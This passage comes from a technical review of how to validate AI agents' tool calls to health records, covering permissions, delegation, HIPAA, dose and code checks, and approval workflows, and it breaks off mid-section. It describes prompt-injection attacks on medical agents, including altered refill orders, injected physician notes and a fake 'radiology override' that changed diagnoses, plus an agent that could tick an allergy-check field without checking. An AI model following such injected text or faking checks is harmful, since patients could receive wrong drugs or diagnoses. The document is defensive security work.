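*We standardized how to get health data*, a blog post from the FHIR software company Health Samurai, points out that a server which silently ignores a search filter it does not recognise will return more data than the app asked for. If the model misspells the patient filter, the result could include every patient whose records the token covers. The post describes HealthClaw Guardrails, an open-source program that sits between agents and the health record and is meant to reject or report unrecognised filters.

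### The user's permissions or a service account

An agent can use the user's permissions or those of a separate service account. A service account that can open every chart recreates the confused deputy problem, because someone without access to a chart could get the agent to open it for them.

Fire Arrow's *MCP for FHIR*, a software vendor's white paper, recommends two credentials, one for the agent and one for the user it acts for. The health record server then applies the user's permissions and logs both identities. According to the paper, the most common mistake is to authenticate the agent but lose the user's identity on the way to the server. The server then can't apply that user's limits, and the log names only the agent. The remedy is to reject any request that doesn't identify a user.

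For jobs that run with no user present, such as overnight summaries, Fire Arrow's *AI agents on FHIR* recommends a service account limited to the exact operations the job needs. It also argues that an agent confined to the user's permissions can at worst produce a confused query, not an unauthorised read. That is reasonable for a patient who can see only one record, but too optimistic for a hospital doctor, whose permissions may include patient 1002's chart. The validator therefore still has to limit the agent to the patient in the session.

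An agent often needs fewer permissions than its user. A doctor may prescribe opioids, but an agent that renews metformin should not be able to, so a call should require both the doctor and the agent to have permission. The Argonaut Project's draft goes further and grants only the access that five sources all allow: the app's request, the signed ticket it presents, the app's own eligibility, the rules for that type of ticket, and the policies and technical limits of the organisation that holds the data. The organisation's software must reject any ticket containing a limit it does not recognise, because ignoring the limit would release too much data.

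### Parents and other proxies

When a parent messages a clinic about a child, the requester and the patient are different people, so a validator that required them to match would block legitimate requests. HL7's specification allows for this difference by identifying the logged-in user separately from the patient. The user can be a relative or a representative of several patients.

The validator should look for a recorded authority to act for the child. A sentence in the message such as "I am her mother" is only a claim, and even if it is true, the sender may not have that authority. The Argonaut Project's draft requires each proxy to have exactly one coded reason for access, based on grounds such as guardianship or a power of attorney. It leaves out family relationships because being someone's daughter or spouse does not confer authority.

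According to the draft, proxy policies depend on the type of authority and the patient's age. The validator therefore needs to check the proxy's authority at each call, since a parent's access may have narrowed on the child's last birthday. If a parent has two children, each session also needs to cover only one of them, or the agent could renew the wrong child's medicine.

The validator should separately check who can read a message thread before it lets the agent reply. For example, if a 15-year-old asks about a confidential test result, a parent with access to the account might read the answer.

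### The altered metformin calls

The identity term in the rule for running a call, I(c,F), can now be written out in full:

```
I(c,F)  ⇔  the patient in c is the patient in the session
         ∧  every record named in c belongs to that patient
         ∧  the requester may take this action for that patient
         ∧  the agent may take this action
         ∧  the recipient is allowed for that patient and action
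```

Altered call A names patient 1002, but the session is for patient 1001, so the first condition is false and the validator rejects the call, even if the nurse also looks after patient 1002. The pharmacy check would also fail, because PH-42 is not on file for patient 1001. But patients change pharmacies, so a hospital might hold a call that differs only in the pharmacy until someone confirms it.

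The check has nothing to compare the dose with. If the attacker changed only the dose, to 5,000 mg, the order would still name the right patient, requester, agent and pharmacy, and every identity condition would be true. Call B passes for the same reason, since permission to prescribe metformin for patient 1001 does not specify how much the patient should take.

### Delegation between agents

Checking permission becomes harder when one agent passes work to another. The receiving agent can confirm which agent sent the request, but that does not show what the original person authorised.

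*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) tests a solution on a simulated insurance claim. A reimbursement client starts the claim, a patient's agent draws up the authorisation, a hospital's agent validates the claim, and an insurer's agent decides on it. Each request carries the sending agent's signature and a separate record of the authorisation, which contains the permitted amount, beneficiary and treatment, the chain of agents, an expiry time and a single-use number. The agents protect that record with a code computed from a shared secret key, so no one without the key can alter it unnoticed.

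The researchers made 15 kinds of changes, such as impersonating a sender, raising the amount, adding an unauthorised agent to the chain or reusing an old authorisation. The checks rejected 14. They accepted one in which the hospital's agent gained an extra permission to approve reimbursements, because the code confirmed the order of the agents without comparing their permissions. This was a test of one component, and an outsider without the key could not have used the same change against the whole system. The missing rule is that permissions may only shrink as agents pass work along:

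```
permissions(next agent) ⊆ permissions(previous agent)
```

The researchers found a more serious weakness in a separate test, where they assumed that the hospital's agent was malicious and had the shared key. The agent raised the maximum payment from €120 to €9,000, recomputed the protective code and signed the request with its own valid signature. The request passed every check, including the insurer's. The shared key proved that some trusted agent had produced the authorisation, but not that the authorised amount was unchanged.

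Donno and colleagues changed the messages directly, so their results do not show whether injected text could make an agent change them. But an honest hospital agent that had read a letter containing injected instructions would have the same key and signature as their malicious agent. Donno and colleagues suggest keeping the originator's signature on the authorisation throughout, or using credentials that each agent can restrict but not expand.

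The full set of added checks took a median of about 5 milliseconds, excluding network delays. Standards for this kind of delegation are still at an early stage. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026), a first draft, proposes a way to combine existing authorisation standards for agents that act for users.

### HIPAA and tool calls

The Security Rule of HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, covers electronic records. The rule's *Technical safeguards* section in the eCFR requires systems to admit only people or "software programs" that have been granted access rights. An agent is a software program, so a hospital should decide what the agent can access instead of letting it access everything its server can. The rule also requires unique identifiers for users, procedures to verify who is seeking access, a way to get records in an emergency, and mechanisms to record and examine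 activity.

The audit requirement is a strong reason to keep the four identities separate. Health.mil's *Access Controls* (2022), guidance for the US military health system, explains that unique identifiers link a user to actions taken "by or on behalf of" that user. A log that shows only a shared service account breaks this link. Health Samurai's post notes that a compliance officer cannot tell from such a log which agent read which records, or for which patient. For the refill, a useful entry would name the nurse, the refill agent, patient 1001, the tool, the recipient and the time. Fire Arrow's paper adds that one tool call often causes several requests to the health record, so the log should link them.

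HealthClaw keeps patient information out of its audit entries so that reviewers can read them safely. But replaying a validator's decision after a wrong order requires the dose, the prescription and the other facts the validator used. A hospital may therefore need two logs, with tighter access to the one that contains clinical details.

HIPAA's Privacy Rule includes a minimum-necessary standard, which generally limits the use, disclosure and requesting of health information to what a purpose requires. *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, guidance from the US health department (HHS), exempts disclosures to healthcare providers, and requests by them, for treatment. A hospital may also let staff who treat patients see entire records if its policies justify this. The standard therefore does not by itself require a refill agent to read only entries about metformin. It matters more for an agent that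 prepares insurance claims. HHS lets organizations handle routine requests through standard protocols without reviewing each one, so a fixed list of the fields each tool may return would fit the rule well.

Restricting what an agent reads is useful even for treatment, because it limits the hostile text that can reach the model and the data the model can leak. HealthClaw shortens patients' names to initials and birth dates to years, and masks record numbers, before the model receives them. But when the agent reads a letter that belongs in someone else's chart, the model then has less information to help it notice the mismatch.

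Recent changes to HIPAA do not alter these points. A revised Privacy Rule, published on November 19, 2026, leaves the Security Rule unchanged, according to National Law Review's *Department of Health and Human Services Finalizes Major HIPAA Privacy Rule Overhaul*. National Law Review's *OCR Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes* reports that, after public comments, the health department dropped its proposal to exempt some care coordination from the minimum-necessary standard. A proposed update to the Security Rule would require yearly penetration tests, in which security staff try to break into the system. Final action on the update is projected for July 2027, according to Mondaq's *Final Action On HIPAA Security Rule Modifications Now Projected For July 2027*.

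### A healthcare company's nine agents

Maiti (March 2026) found no published regulatory guidance specific to the security of autonomous agents in healthcare, and mapped a healthcare company's controls to HIPAA's general rules. The paper is a rare account of agents in use at such a company, although the tasks it describes are in software development, operations and security, not patient care.

It covers 90 days in which the company tightened its agents' security in stages. At the start, the agents' machines had no firewall. A security audit on March 11 found four serious problems on three machines, including files of stored credentials that any program on the machine could read. The company fixed all four that day.

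The auditor was itself an AI agent with remote access to all nine machines. Maiti acknowledges that this made it the most valuable target. The company limited what the auditor's account could do and recorded its actions in a log that the auditor could not change.

The strongest controls were a separate program for credentials, per-agent limits on outgoing connections and isolated containers, but these were still planned at the time. The paper's summary presents them as deployed, while its description of the agents' machines lists them as the target of a migration. Maiti argues that the full design would directly mitigate nine of eleven known attack patterns, but reports no attack success rates. This insider's account is therefore good evidence of how poorly secured real agents can be, but it offers little evidence of how well the remedies work.

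### A redesign tested with 500 attacks

In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) measured how much limited access helps. The test application writes medical reports, including reports on whether a patient has Covid-19, from synthetic patient records and real chest X-rays. Kearns compared two designs using five models: three from OpenAI (GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

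In the baseline, one agent had access to every tool and all the data. The application assembled the prompt from copies of the data on the user's side, which a logged-in user could read and change. It also reused one conversation for different requests, so an injection in one user's request could retrieve another patient's report.

The redesigned system built prompts on the server and divided the work among four agents. One chose which agents to use and had no access to patient data. Another retrieved the patient's records. A third compared X-rays without access to the patient's demographic details and ran Covid-Net, an image classifier that estimates the probability of Covid-19. The fourth wrote the report. Each agent had a list of permitted tools, and the software blocked calls to any others. A detector screened the text of each request, and a final check looked for unauthorised tool calls.

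Kearns wrote 20 attacks for each of three routes: the user's network requests, free-text fields in the record, and notes attached to the reference X-rays that the application retrieves. Kearns ran all 60 attacks once per model on the baseline design, but only 40 once per model on the redesign, because users could no longer edit the prompt through network requests. There were 500 trials in total.

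Network attacks succeeded 59% of the time against the baseline. The redesign cut the success rate of poisoned retrieval from 31% to 10% and that of injected record fields from 42% to 25%. How much the redesign helped depended heavily on the attacker's goal.

| Attacker's goal | Trials per design | Baseline | Redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the diagnosis through record fields | 30 | 76.7% | 73.3% |
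| Change the diagnosis through retrieved notes | 50 | 48.0% | 20.0% |
| Disclose data or hidden instructions | 70 | 12.9% | 4.3% |
| Make the agent misuse a tool | 25 | 28.0% | 0% |
| Replace the report with other text | 25 | 40.0% | 0% |
| All goals outside the report task (last three combined) | 120 | 21.7% | 2.5% |

Seven attacks on the baseline disclosed a patient's record, but none on the redesign did. The tool lists were clearly useful. In six of the seven tool-misuse trials that the redesign stopped, the model still followed the injected text and tried to make the attacker's call, but the software blocked the call because the model did not have permission to make it.

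The report-writing agent needed no extra permission to change a diagnosis, because stating a diagnosis was its job. Of the 35 attacks that succeeded against the redesign, 32 changed the Covid-19 result or its probability. Two attacks written as physicians' notes, each giving a specific probability, passed the detector and worked on every model under both designs. A retrieved note that claimed a verified radiology override, with an invented ticket number, worked on four of the five models even after the redesign.

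Kearns suggests that poisoned retrieval became less effective because retrieved notes now reached the report writer only through the X-ray agent's structured output, while the record fields still reached the writer directly. The study did not log enough data to confirm this.

The redesign also raised accuracy from 72.5% to 86.5% across 800 reports generated without attacks. Typical reports took between 5 and 72 seconds longer, depending on the model and the type of report.

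Kearns tested the redesign only as a whole, so the cause of most of the improvement is unknown. The detector accounts for at most six of the 43 trials in which an attack worked on the baseline but failed on the redesign, and the tool lists account for another six. The remaining 31 could be due to any of the other changes or to chance. Five attacks worked only on the redesign. The baseline was also unusually insecure, and a single agent with server-built prompts and a short tool list might have done nearly as well as four agents.

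The models were all small and cheap, and larger ones might resist more of the attacks. Kearns was the only person who scored the results, sorted the attacks by goal after seeing the results, and did not test attackers who adapt. Kearns's employer is a partner of Mendix, whose software the application uses, though it had no role in the study. The gap between 2.5% and 73.3% is probably too large for these limits to explain, but the exact percentages would be a poor guide to another hospital's risk.

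Kearns proposes that ordinary code should write Covid-Net's probability into the report after the model has finished, and flag any sentence that disagrees with it. Injected text could then no longer change the number unnoticed. Kearns did not test this, and it works only for values that a trusted program produces, so it would not cover a new metformin dose that exists only in an outside letter.

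## Checking record structure, doses, units and codes

A tool call can have the right patient and pharmacy and still be wrong because a field is missing, the dose is too high or the code belongs to a different drug. Models make these mistakes even without an attacker. In *Cura 1T*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested Kimi K2.6, a general model with a trillion parameters, on the health record tasks in MedAgentBench, and it completed 84.7% of them. Most failures happened when the model wrote to the record. It often identified the right clinical action but left out a required field, used a wrong code or wrote an order that did not match the request. The researchers also built a healthcare model, Cura 1T, by training Kimi partly on similar orders for other patients. It completed 94.0% of the tasks, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8.

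One task required a referral to orthopaedic surgery with "stat" (immediate) priority. Kimi used the correct referral code but set the priority to "routine". Because "routine" is a permitted priority, the error would pass a check of the record's format. Checks on a call's content therefore range in strength from checking only its form, the weakest, to comparing it with an independent source, the strongest.

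### Required fields and profiles

HL7's guidance on validating a FHIR resource starts with checking which fields are present and what type of value each holds, as a tool's schema does. Validation also covers codes, rules that link one field to another, and profiles, which are sets of extra rules for a particular country or use.

A prescription record can pass a profile check and still lack basic information. HL7's *US Core MedicationRequest Profile*, which sets minimum rules for US prescription records, always requires a status, an intent (such as a plan or an order), a drug and a patient. An actual order must also name who requested it. The dose, route and timing are optional, so an order for metformin with no dose would pass. The profile also allows the "patient" to be a group of people. For orders that an agent writes, a hospital needs a stricter profile that requires a dose, unit, frequency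 and route and permits only a single patient.

The stricter profile should also forbid fields that the agent doesn't need. A FHIR medication order can include a true-or-false field called `doNotPerform` which, when true, makes the order an instruction not to give the drug. A check of only the drug and dose would miss this. An order can also hold free-text dosing instructions beside the structured dose, so the dose field could contain 500 mg while the text reads "take ten tablets". Ordinary code can prevent this mismatch by generating the text from the structured fields.

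A program can ask a FHIR server to check an order before creating it, using the `$validate` operation. The request should name the hospital's profile, because otherwise the server may apply only general rules. The server then returns a list of problems. According to HL7, it returns "200 OK", the usual web success code, even when the order is invalid, so a validator that checked only this code would accept invalid orders. An error response means that the server could not check the order, so the term E in the rule for running a call is false and the call does not run. Even a clean result does not guarantee that the server will accept the order when the program submits it.

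HL7 advises caution about full validation in live systems. Validation can be slow, and one odd value can cause a system to discard a whole record, including old data that nobody can now correct. These are good reasons to be lenient with records arriving from another hospital. They apply much less to an agent's draft order, because the agent can correct the draft and send it again.

Agents are good at correcting format errors. In *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability*, Shen (2026) had three small open models write structured decisions for 320 clinical scenarios. The output met the required format 89.0% of the time. After a program listed the errors and gave each model up to three more attempts, the figure rose to 99.0%. Almost all the failures were notation errors, such as writing BD, an international abbreviation for "twice daily", where the format required BID.

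Shen's format also includes a field for whether the model has checked the patient's allergies, but the only accepted value is "true". If the model enters "false", the program returns an error and requests a correction. The model can then pass by changing the value to "true" without looking up any allergies. A validator should drop such fields and look up the allergies itself.

### References to other records

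An order can refer to other records, such as the visit at which it was written, the diagnosis that justifies it or an earlier order that it fulfils. HL7 treats checking that these records exist as a "business rule" outside the FHIR specification, along with checking for duplicates and permissions. A server may therefore accept an order that refers to a visit that never took place.

When the hospital's validator looks up which patient each referenced record belongs to, it should also confirm that the record exists and is the right type, and that nobody has cancelled it or marked it as an error. For the metformin refill, the reference to the active prescription matters most because later checks rely on it.

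A reference in an order can point to content that the model wrote. US Core lets an order identify its drug by pointing to a Medication resource, and the order itself can contain that resource. The lookup would succeed, but the validator would be reading the model's own description of the drug. References to an outside server are also risky, since whoever runs that server can change the content after the check. An agent's orders should cite only records that the hospital already holds.

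### Comparing units

The number in a dose can't be interpreted without its unit. If the limit for a drug is 2,000 mg and the model writes "5 g", a check that compares only the numbers will accept the dose because 5 is less than 2,000, even though 5 g is two and a half times the limit.

FHIR uses UCUM, a code system for units. Schadow and McDonald (2024), in *The Unified Code for Units of Measure*, define each unit by a numeric factor and a set of exponents on base units:

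```
unit = factor × base₁^e₁ × base₂^e₂ × ... × baseₙ^eₙ
```

A program can convert one unit into another by a fixed factor only if their dimensional exponents match. Grams and milligrams both measure mass and differ by a factor of 1,000, so 5 g becomes 5,000 mg. Milligrams measure mass and millilitres measure volume, so their exponents differ, and converting between them requires the concentration of the particular liquid. If the validator doesn't have that concentration, it should hold the call.

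Schadow and McDonald allow software two levels of conformance. Fully conformant programs compare units by meaning, while programs with limited conformance may compare them as text and miss that two expressions are equivalent. A validator needs full conformance, or a short list of permitted units with fixed conversions. Shen's format accepts "mcg" for micrograms, which is common in US prescribing but is not a valid UCUM code; UCUM uses "ug".

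UCUM also lets people add notes in curly braces, but software must ignore these notes. A dose of 2,000 "mg{daily}" therefore means 2,000 mg each time, and an order to take it twice a day would total 4,000 mg. Similarly, "2 {tablet}" means only the number 2, so the validator has to get the tablet's strength from the drug code to find the dose in milligrams.

### Dose limits

Once the units match, the validator can calculate the daily total and compare it with a limit:

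```
dose × times per day ≤ limit(drug, route, age, weight, kidney function)
```

Altered call A orders 5,000 mg of extended-release metformin twice a day, for a daily total of 10,000 mg. If the hospital limits that tablet to 2,000 mg a day, the order is five times the limit and fails the check.

The limit has to depend on the patient. A single 1,000 mg dose of paracetamol is ordinary for an adult but dangerous for a toddler, whose dose might be 15 mg per kilogram of body weight. Route also matters, because a drug injected into a vein can have a much stronger effect than the same amount swallowed. For metformin, the limit should fall to zero when kidney function is very poor. If the latest kidney test is missing or too old, the validator should hold the refill.

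These limits are only as reliable as the patient data used to calculate them. A 10 kg toddler weighs 22 pounds, and if someone records 22 as kilograms, the limit for one dose of paracetamol rises from 150 mg to 330 mg. An attacker who can write to the intake form could raise the limit deliberately in the same way. The validator should therefore use a weight that staff measured, and hold the call if that weight differs sharply from the previous one.

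Maximum dose limits also miss many serious errors. For example, some patients take 1 mg of warfarin a day to prevent blood clots and others take 10 mg, so a tenfold error in a 1 mg order can stay within the limit. Comparing the new order with the patient's current prescription would reveal the error.

### Codes that exist and codes a field allows

Clinical software identifies most things by code. RxNorm covers drugs, including their strength and form, while the National Drug Code (NDC) identifies particular manufacturers' products and packages. LOINC covers tests, and SNOMED CT covers conditions, procedures and much else. A code can be wrong because it does not exist, the field does not allow it, or it means something the clinician did not intend.

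Models often invent codes when they produce them from memory. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 to assign SNOMED CT codes to phrases in hospital discharge summaries. Between 11% and 19% of the codes did not exist in the current US release. Some had been retired, and others came from another country's edition. A lookup catches all of these if it uses the same edition and version as the hospital.

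The next check is whether the code belongs in its field. A LOINC code for a sodium test is real, but it cannot identify the drug in a prescription. FHIR groups the codes meant for a field into a value set and links that set to the field through a binding. HL7's *BindingStrength* defines four levels of binding strength, and only one excludes every code outside the set.

| Binding | May the field hold a code from outside the set? | Example in a medication order |
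|---|---|---|
| Required | No | Status and intent |
| Extensible | Yes, if a person judges that nothing in the set fits | Drug and route in US Core |
| Preferred | Yes, though HL7 encourages using the set | Dose unit in US Core, which must still be a UCUM code |
| Example | Yes | Drug in the International Patient Access profile |

The last row comes from another HL7 profile for the same kind of record, whose value set for drugs is only illustrative. A program cannot make the human judgement that an extensible binding calls for, so the hospital's own profile should have a required binding between the drug field and the hospital's list of permitted drugs. HL7 describes this kind of narrowing as one of the basic reasons profiles exist.

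The validator can check a code by sending it to a terminology server with the `$validate-code` operation. The server reports whether the code is in the value set and can also check the label supplied with it. In HL7's example, a request pairs the LOINC code 1963-8 with the label "test". The server rejects the pair and returns the correct label, for bicarbonate in serum. This is a simple way to catch a model that has named one test and written the code for another. It doesn't catch errors where the code and label match but are both wrong.

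Someone manipulating the model could exploit a weakness in the operation. FHIR lets one field hold several codes for the same thing, and the server returns "true" if any one of them is in the value set. The server may also check whether the codes conflict, but it does not have to. US Core allows an NDC code beside the RxNorm code, so an order could pair the RxNorm code for ordinary metformin with the NDC code for a different drug. If the validator reads the RxNorm code and the pharmacy's software reads the NDC code, the patient gets the wrong drug. The remedy is to accept only an RxNorm code from the model and have ordinary software add the NDC code from a published mapping.

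### Codes that mean what the clinician intended

Software can also prevent a model from producing an invalid code. Ferber and colleagues did this with MIRA, their emergency department agent, by blocking any output not on a list of permitted options, such as 246 codes for blood tests. The agent still made mistakes when choosing among valid options. A physician reviewed 468 of its prescriptions and judged the route wrong in 15, the dose in 11 and the unit in 8. These rates are low, but checking the format or codes would not have caught the errors.

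Born and colleagues found a larger gap between valid and correct codes. In one version of their test, models picked each code from five real candidates found by a search, which almost eliminated invented codes. But only 16% to 20% of the assigned codes were right, compared with about 70% without the search. The researchers used a basic search that they had not tried to optimise. They also work for a company that sells a competing product, and they used that product to help build the answer key. The accuracy figures are therefore rough, but the test still shows that a system can produce real codes nearly every time and choose the wrong ones.

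*Schema-Grounded LLM Extraction for FHIR Patient Digital Twins* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a small sample. Its software converts clinical notes into FHIR records, checks them and repairs the errors it finds. In 20 notes, 3 format errors and 12 codes that were too broad or too narrow remained after repair. In Ghafouri's test with planted errors, a rule checker caught none of the valid but wrong codes.

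To find such a code, the validator has to compare it with a source the model did not write, which for a refill is the active prescription. The comparison should use RxNorm codes, because two manufacturers' versions of the same tablet have different NDC codes and a pharmacy may properly supply either.

A new order has no earlier prescription to check against, so the validator must rely on the clinician's request, which may be too brief to show what the clinician wants. Du, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*, tested 14 models on doctors' shorthand. On tasks that changed the record, the models scored 76.1% on average. When the request left out the verb, they scored 55.6%, because it was unclear whether the doctor wanted to place an order or check an existing one. Code cannot determine an intention that the request leaves out, so the validator should hold such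 a call until the doctor clarifies it.

### Altered call A

The resource and terminology terms in the rule for running a call can now be written out:

```
R(c,F)  ⇔  every field the hospital requires is present
         ∧  every record named in c exists and is current
         ∧  the daily dose is within the limit for this patient
         ∧  no recorded allergy or serious interaction rules out the drug

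T(c,F)  ⇔  every code exists in the release the hospital uses
         ∧  every code is in the value set for its field
         ∧  every unit converts to the unit of its limit
         ∧  for a refill, the drug matches the active prescription
```

Call A would already have failed on its patient number. If the attacker had corrected the patient and the pharmacy, the remaining checks would give these results:

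| Check | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Pass | Every field is present and has the right type |
| Unit | Pass | Milligrams convert to the unit of the limit |
| Dose limit | Fail | 10,000 mg a day exceeds 2,000 mg |
| Code exists | Pass | Extended-release metformin is a real product |
| Code allowed | Pass | The tablet is on the hospital's drug list |
| Drug matches prescription | Fail | The patient takes the ordinary tablet |

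If the attacker had also left the dose at 500 mg, only the last check would have stopped the order. Switching to the extended-release tablet at that dose would probably do little harm. The same swap is much more dangerous with opioids, because an extended-release tablet can contain a dose meant to last 12 hours.

### Allergies, interactions and false alarms

An allergy check that only compares codes would miss an order for amoxicillin in a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy, because the two codes differ even though amoxicillin is a type of penicillin. To catch this, the validator needs a table that links each drug to its ingredients and family. To check for drug interactions, it needs a list of dangerous pairs and the patient's full set of current medications.

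Ferber and colleagues had a physician look for such problems in MIRA's prescriptions for 56 patients. The physician found no allergy conflicts, serious interactions or doses unsuited to the patient's kidneys. With so few patients, the true rate of each problem could still be as high as about 5%. The test also didn't include any attempts to mislead the agent.

The physician found three cases of duplicate treatment, in which a patient received the same drug twice or two drugs with a similar purpose. All three were clinically reasonable. One patient was taking two blood thinners, warfarin and enoxaparin, during a planned switch from one to the other. A rule that rejected every duplicate would have blocked all three orders without preventing any harm.

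Clinicians stop reading alerts when many are false alarms, just as they stop reading needless confirmations. Prescribing software already shows doctors many alerts about harmless combinations, and doctors routinely override them. Suppose an agent drafts 1,000 refills a week, two of them dangerous, and a rule holds 50 for review, including both dangerous ones. A clinician would then see 24 harmless refills for every dangerous one. A stricter threshold could worsen this ratio by holding more harmless refills.

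The hospital could also estimate this ratio by replaying a rule on past orders. It can then automatically reject only orders that no clinician there would want, such as 10,000 mg of metformin a day, and hold those that are unusual but sometimes right. A narrower rule can allow a known exception, such as the planned switch between blood thinners, when the record contains a signed plan for it.

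## Checking workflow state and obtaining human approval

A refill order can name the right patient, drug, dose and pharmacy and still be wrong because of when it arrives. Another nurse may have renewed the prescription an hour earlier, or the doctor may have stopped the drug that morning. The same order would have been correct the day before, so the validator can find the problem only by checking the record's current state.

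### An order's states

A state machine is a list of the states something can be in and the changes allowed between them. A medication order needs about five states:

```
draft → awaiting signature → active → completed
  └──────────────┴─────────────┴────→ cancelled
```

The hospital then decides who may make each change. For refills, the rules might look like this:

| Change | Who may make it |
|---|---|
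| Create a draft | The agent or a staff member |
| Draft to awaiting signature | The validator, once every check has passed |
| Awaiting signature to active | A prescriber, by signing |
| Awaiting signature back to draft | The prescriber, or the software after any edit |
| Active to completed | The pharmacy or the record system |
| Draft or awaiting signature to cancelled | A staff member, or the agent for its own drafts |
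| Active to cancelled | A prescriber |

The validator rejects any status change that is not in the table. The table allows no change from "completed" or "cancelled", so reviving an old order means writing a new one, which has to pass all the checks again. FHIR's status codes for medication orders include draft, active, completed and cancelled but not "awaiting signature", so a hospital has to record that step somewhere else, such as in a task assigned to the prescriber.

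Altered call A requested an active order, which the agent may not create. The agent's access scopes would not have stopped it, because permission to create medication orders covers orders of any status. The validator stops it by setting the status to "draft" before running the other checks. Overwriting the status is safe, unlike overwriting the patient number, because a draft can do less than an active order. The validator should still log the attempt and alert someone, since a refill agent has no reason to request an active order. The agent also must not have permission to update orders directly, or it could create a draft and activate it with a second call.

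### Preconditions

Before an order moves forward, the validator should confirm that the facts it depends on still hold. For a metformin refill, the validator should judge the age of the kidney test by the date staff drew the blood, since a result uploaded yesterday may be three years old.

Many orders belong to a visit. If the clinician has already closed the visit, nobody may be watching for the result of a test ordered afterward. A refill has no visit, so the equivalent check is whether the patient's message is still open.

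Duplicates are harder to define. Two nurses sharing an inbox can open the same request, and a patient who hears nothing may send it again. The validator should check for another renewal of the same prescription that is awaiting signature or that the pharmacy has not yet filled. It should not reject an order just because the patient already takes the drug, since that would block every refill.

### Versions and repeated requests

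Health record servers usually number each version of a record, so a program can make a change conditional on the version number. Suppose a draft order is at version 1 when the doctor opens it. The signing software sends a request to make the order active only if it is still at version 1. If someone has edited the draft in the meantime, it is at version 2, and the server rejects the request. In web requests, the program puts the version number in the `If-Match` header.

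This protects only the record that the request changes. Signing the refill does not change the old prescription or the kidney result, so the server would not detect that a doctor had just stopped the prescription. Just before the order becomes active, the validator therefore has to recheck the version of every record it relied on. It also has to repeat its searches, because a newly added allergy is a separate record with no earlier version to compare.

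Version numbers do not stop a request from running twice if the agent's software gets no reply and tries again. Sankar and colleagues' validator prevents this by blocking the action until someone investigates. An idempotency key, a unique token that the software attaches to the request, makes retrying safe. The server saves the key with the result. If a second request has the same key, the server returns the first result without creating anything new. If the key matches but the contents differ, it should refuse the request.

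Ordinary code should generate the key, because a model might make up a new one for each attempt. The code should build the key from the message number and the prescription number rather than the order's contents, because an agent that tries again may write a slightly different order, which would then count as a new request. If a patient sends a message and then phones, staff would record the call as a separate request, so only the duplicate check, not the key, can catch the repeat.

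The workflow term in the rule for running a call can now be written out:

```
W(c,F)  ⇔  the agent may make this change of state
         ∧  every result the action depends on is recent enough
         ∧  the visit or message behind the action is still open
         ∧  no equivalent order is waiting
         ∧  no record the checks relied on has changed
         ∧  any approval the action needs covers exactly this call
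```

### A gateway for medical devices

Stale information is a bigger problem with medical devices, whose readings change by the second. *A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents* (Gerlach and Fischer, 2026) describes a gateway between AI agents and equipment such as patient monitors and ventilators. The agent can read measurements and alarms, but it can only propose changes, such as setting a ventilator to deliver 45% oxygen. Fixed code then checks that the operation is on a permitted list, that it names the right device, that the value is within range (21% to 100% for oxygen) and that the readings are fresh.

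A proposal that passes the gateway's checks waits for approval. The gateway ties it to the device, the operation, the exact values, the proposer, an expiry time, the version of the rules, and the version and fingerprint of the device's state. When someone approves the proposal, the code repeats the rule and state checks, and the approver cannot override a failure. If the checks pass, the gateway only records the approval, and the prototype has no way to send a command to a device.

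Gerlach and Fischer ran 14 tests with scripted sequences of events. The gateway rejected proposals when readings were missing, invalid or too old (the limit was 5 seconds in one case). An update that arrived late did not replace newer data, and a proposal based on version 1 of a device's state failed once version 2 had arrived. Seven tests of the approval step also went as intended, with two proposals approved, one denied, three expired and one left waiting. A counter recorded no attempts to operate a device across 12 read requests and 7 tool calls.

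These were small tests on simulated equipment, with no clinicians involved, and the gateway did not verify who the approver was. The tests carried out no actions, so they did not cover the riskiest moment, between the last check and the action. Gerlach and Fischer add that a recent timestamp does not show that a sensor works or is attached to the right patient.

### The same patient, different orders

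Unlike a deterministic validator, an agent may respond differently to the same task when it is repeated. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) took 50 MedAgentBench tasks that can involve writing to the record and ran each one five times with identical input. They used two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, at two temperatures (the setting that controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word). The table shows the number of tasks.

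| | Qwen, 0.05 | Qwen, 0.7 | Llama, 0.05 | Llama, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one run wrote an order | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Orders differed between runs | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Some runs wrote no order | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Clinical content differed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |

"Orders" here includes recorded observations such as a blood pressure. Among the 28 tasks in the last row, the orders differed in codes in 23 tasks, recorded values in 18, drugs in 5 and doses in 3. These differences often did not affect the benchmark's score. In 22 of Llama's 43 tasks at the higher temperature, all five runs received the same failing grade although their orders differed.

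The models were weak, and at that temperature Llama passed only 18% of its runs. No task passed all five runs with clinical content that differed between them. The study therefore shows that weak agents fail inconsistently, and a stronger agent might be much more consistent. Setting the temperature to zero may not remove the variation in a busy hospital. Both models produced identical text each time when the server handled one request at a time, but 4 of 12 test conditions produced more than one version when it was also handling other traffic.

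MedAgentBench's treatment of writes also limits what these tests can show. It checks only that an agent's order is readable JSON, then returns a success message without sending the order to its record server. When Bellibatlu and colleagues sent an order to the real server, it created the order at the address for that order type but rejected the same order at its general address. In 12 of Llama's 43 tasks, orders went to different addresses on different runs, and the agent received a success message every time.

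An agent in such a test never receives a refusal, so researchers cannot tell whether it would correct its mistake or keep sending the same order. Its orders also never appear in later searches, so the test cannot detect duplicates or version conflicts. This kind of benchmark counts only attempts to place dangerous orders. To test workflow checks, researchers need a server that stores orders, as PhysicianBench's does, and can be reset between runs.

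### Binding approval to the exact call

An agent may write a different order each time, so a clinician has to approve the particular call, not just the task. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) set two conditions for a useful approval. A compromised agent must not be able to produce it, and it must cover exactly the action that then runs. The second condition has a precedent in European payment rules, which link the code a customer enters to the amount and payee on the screen. If either changes, the code stops working.

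For the refill, this could work as follows:

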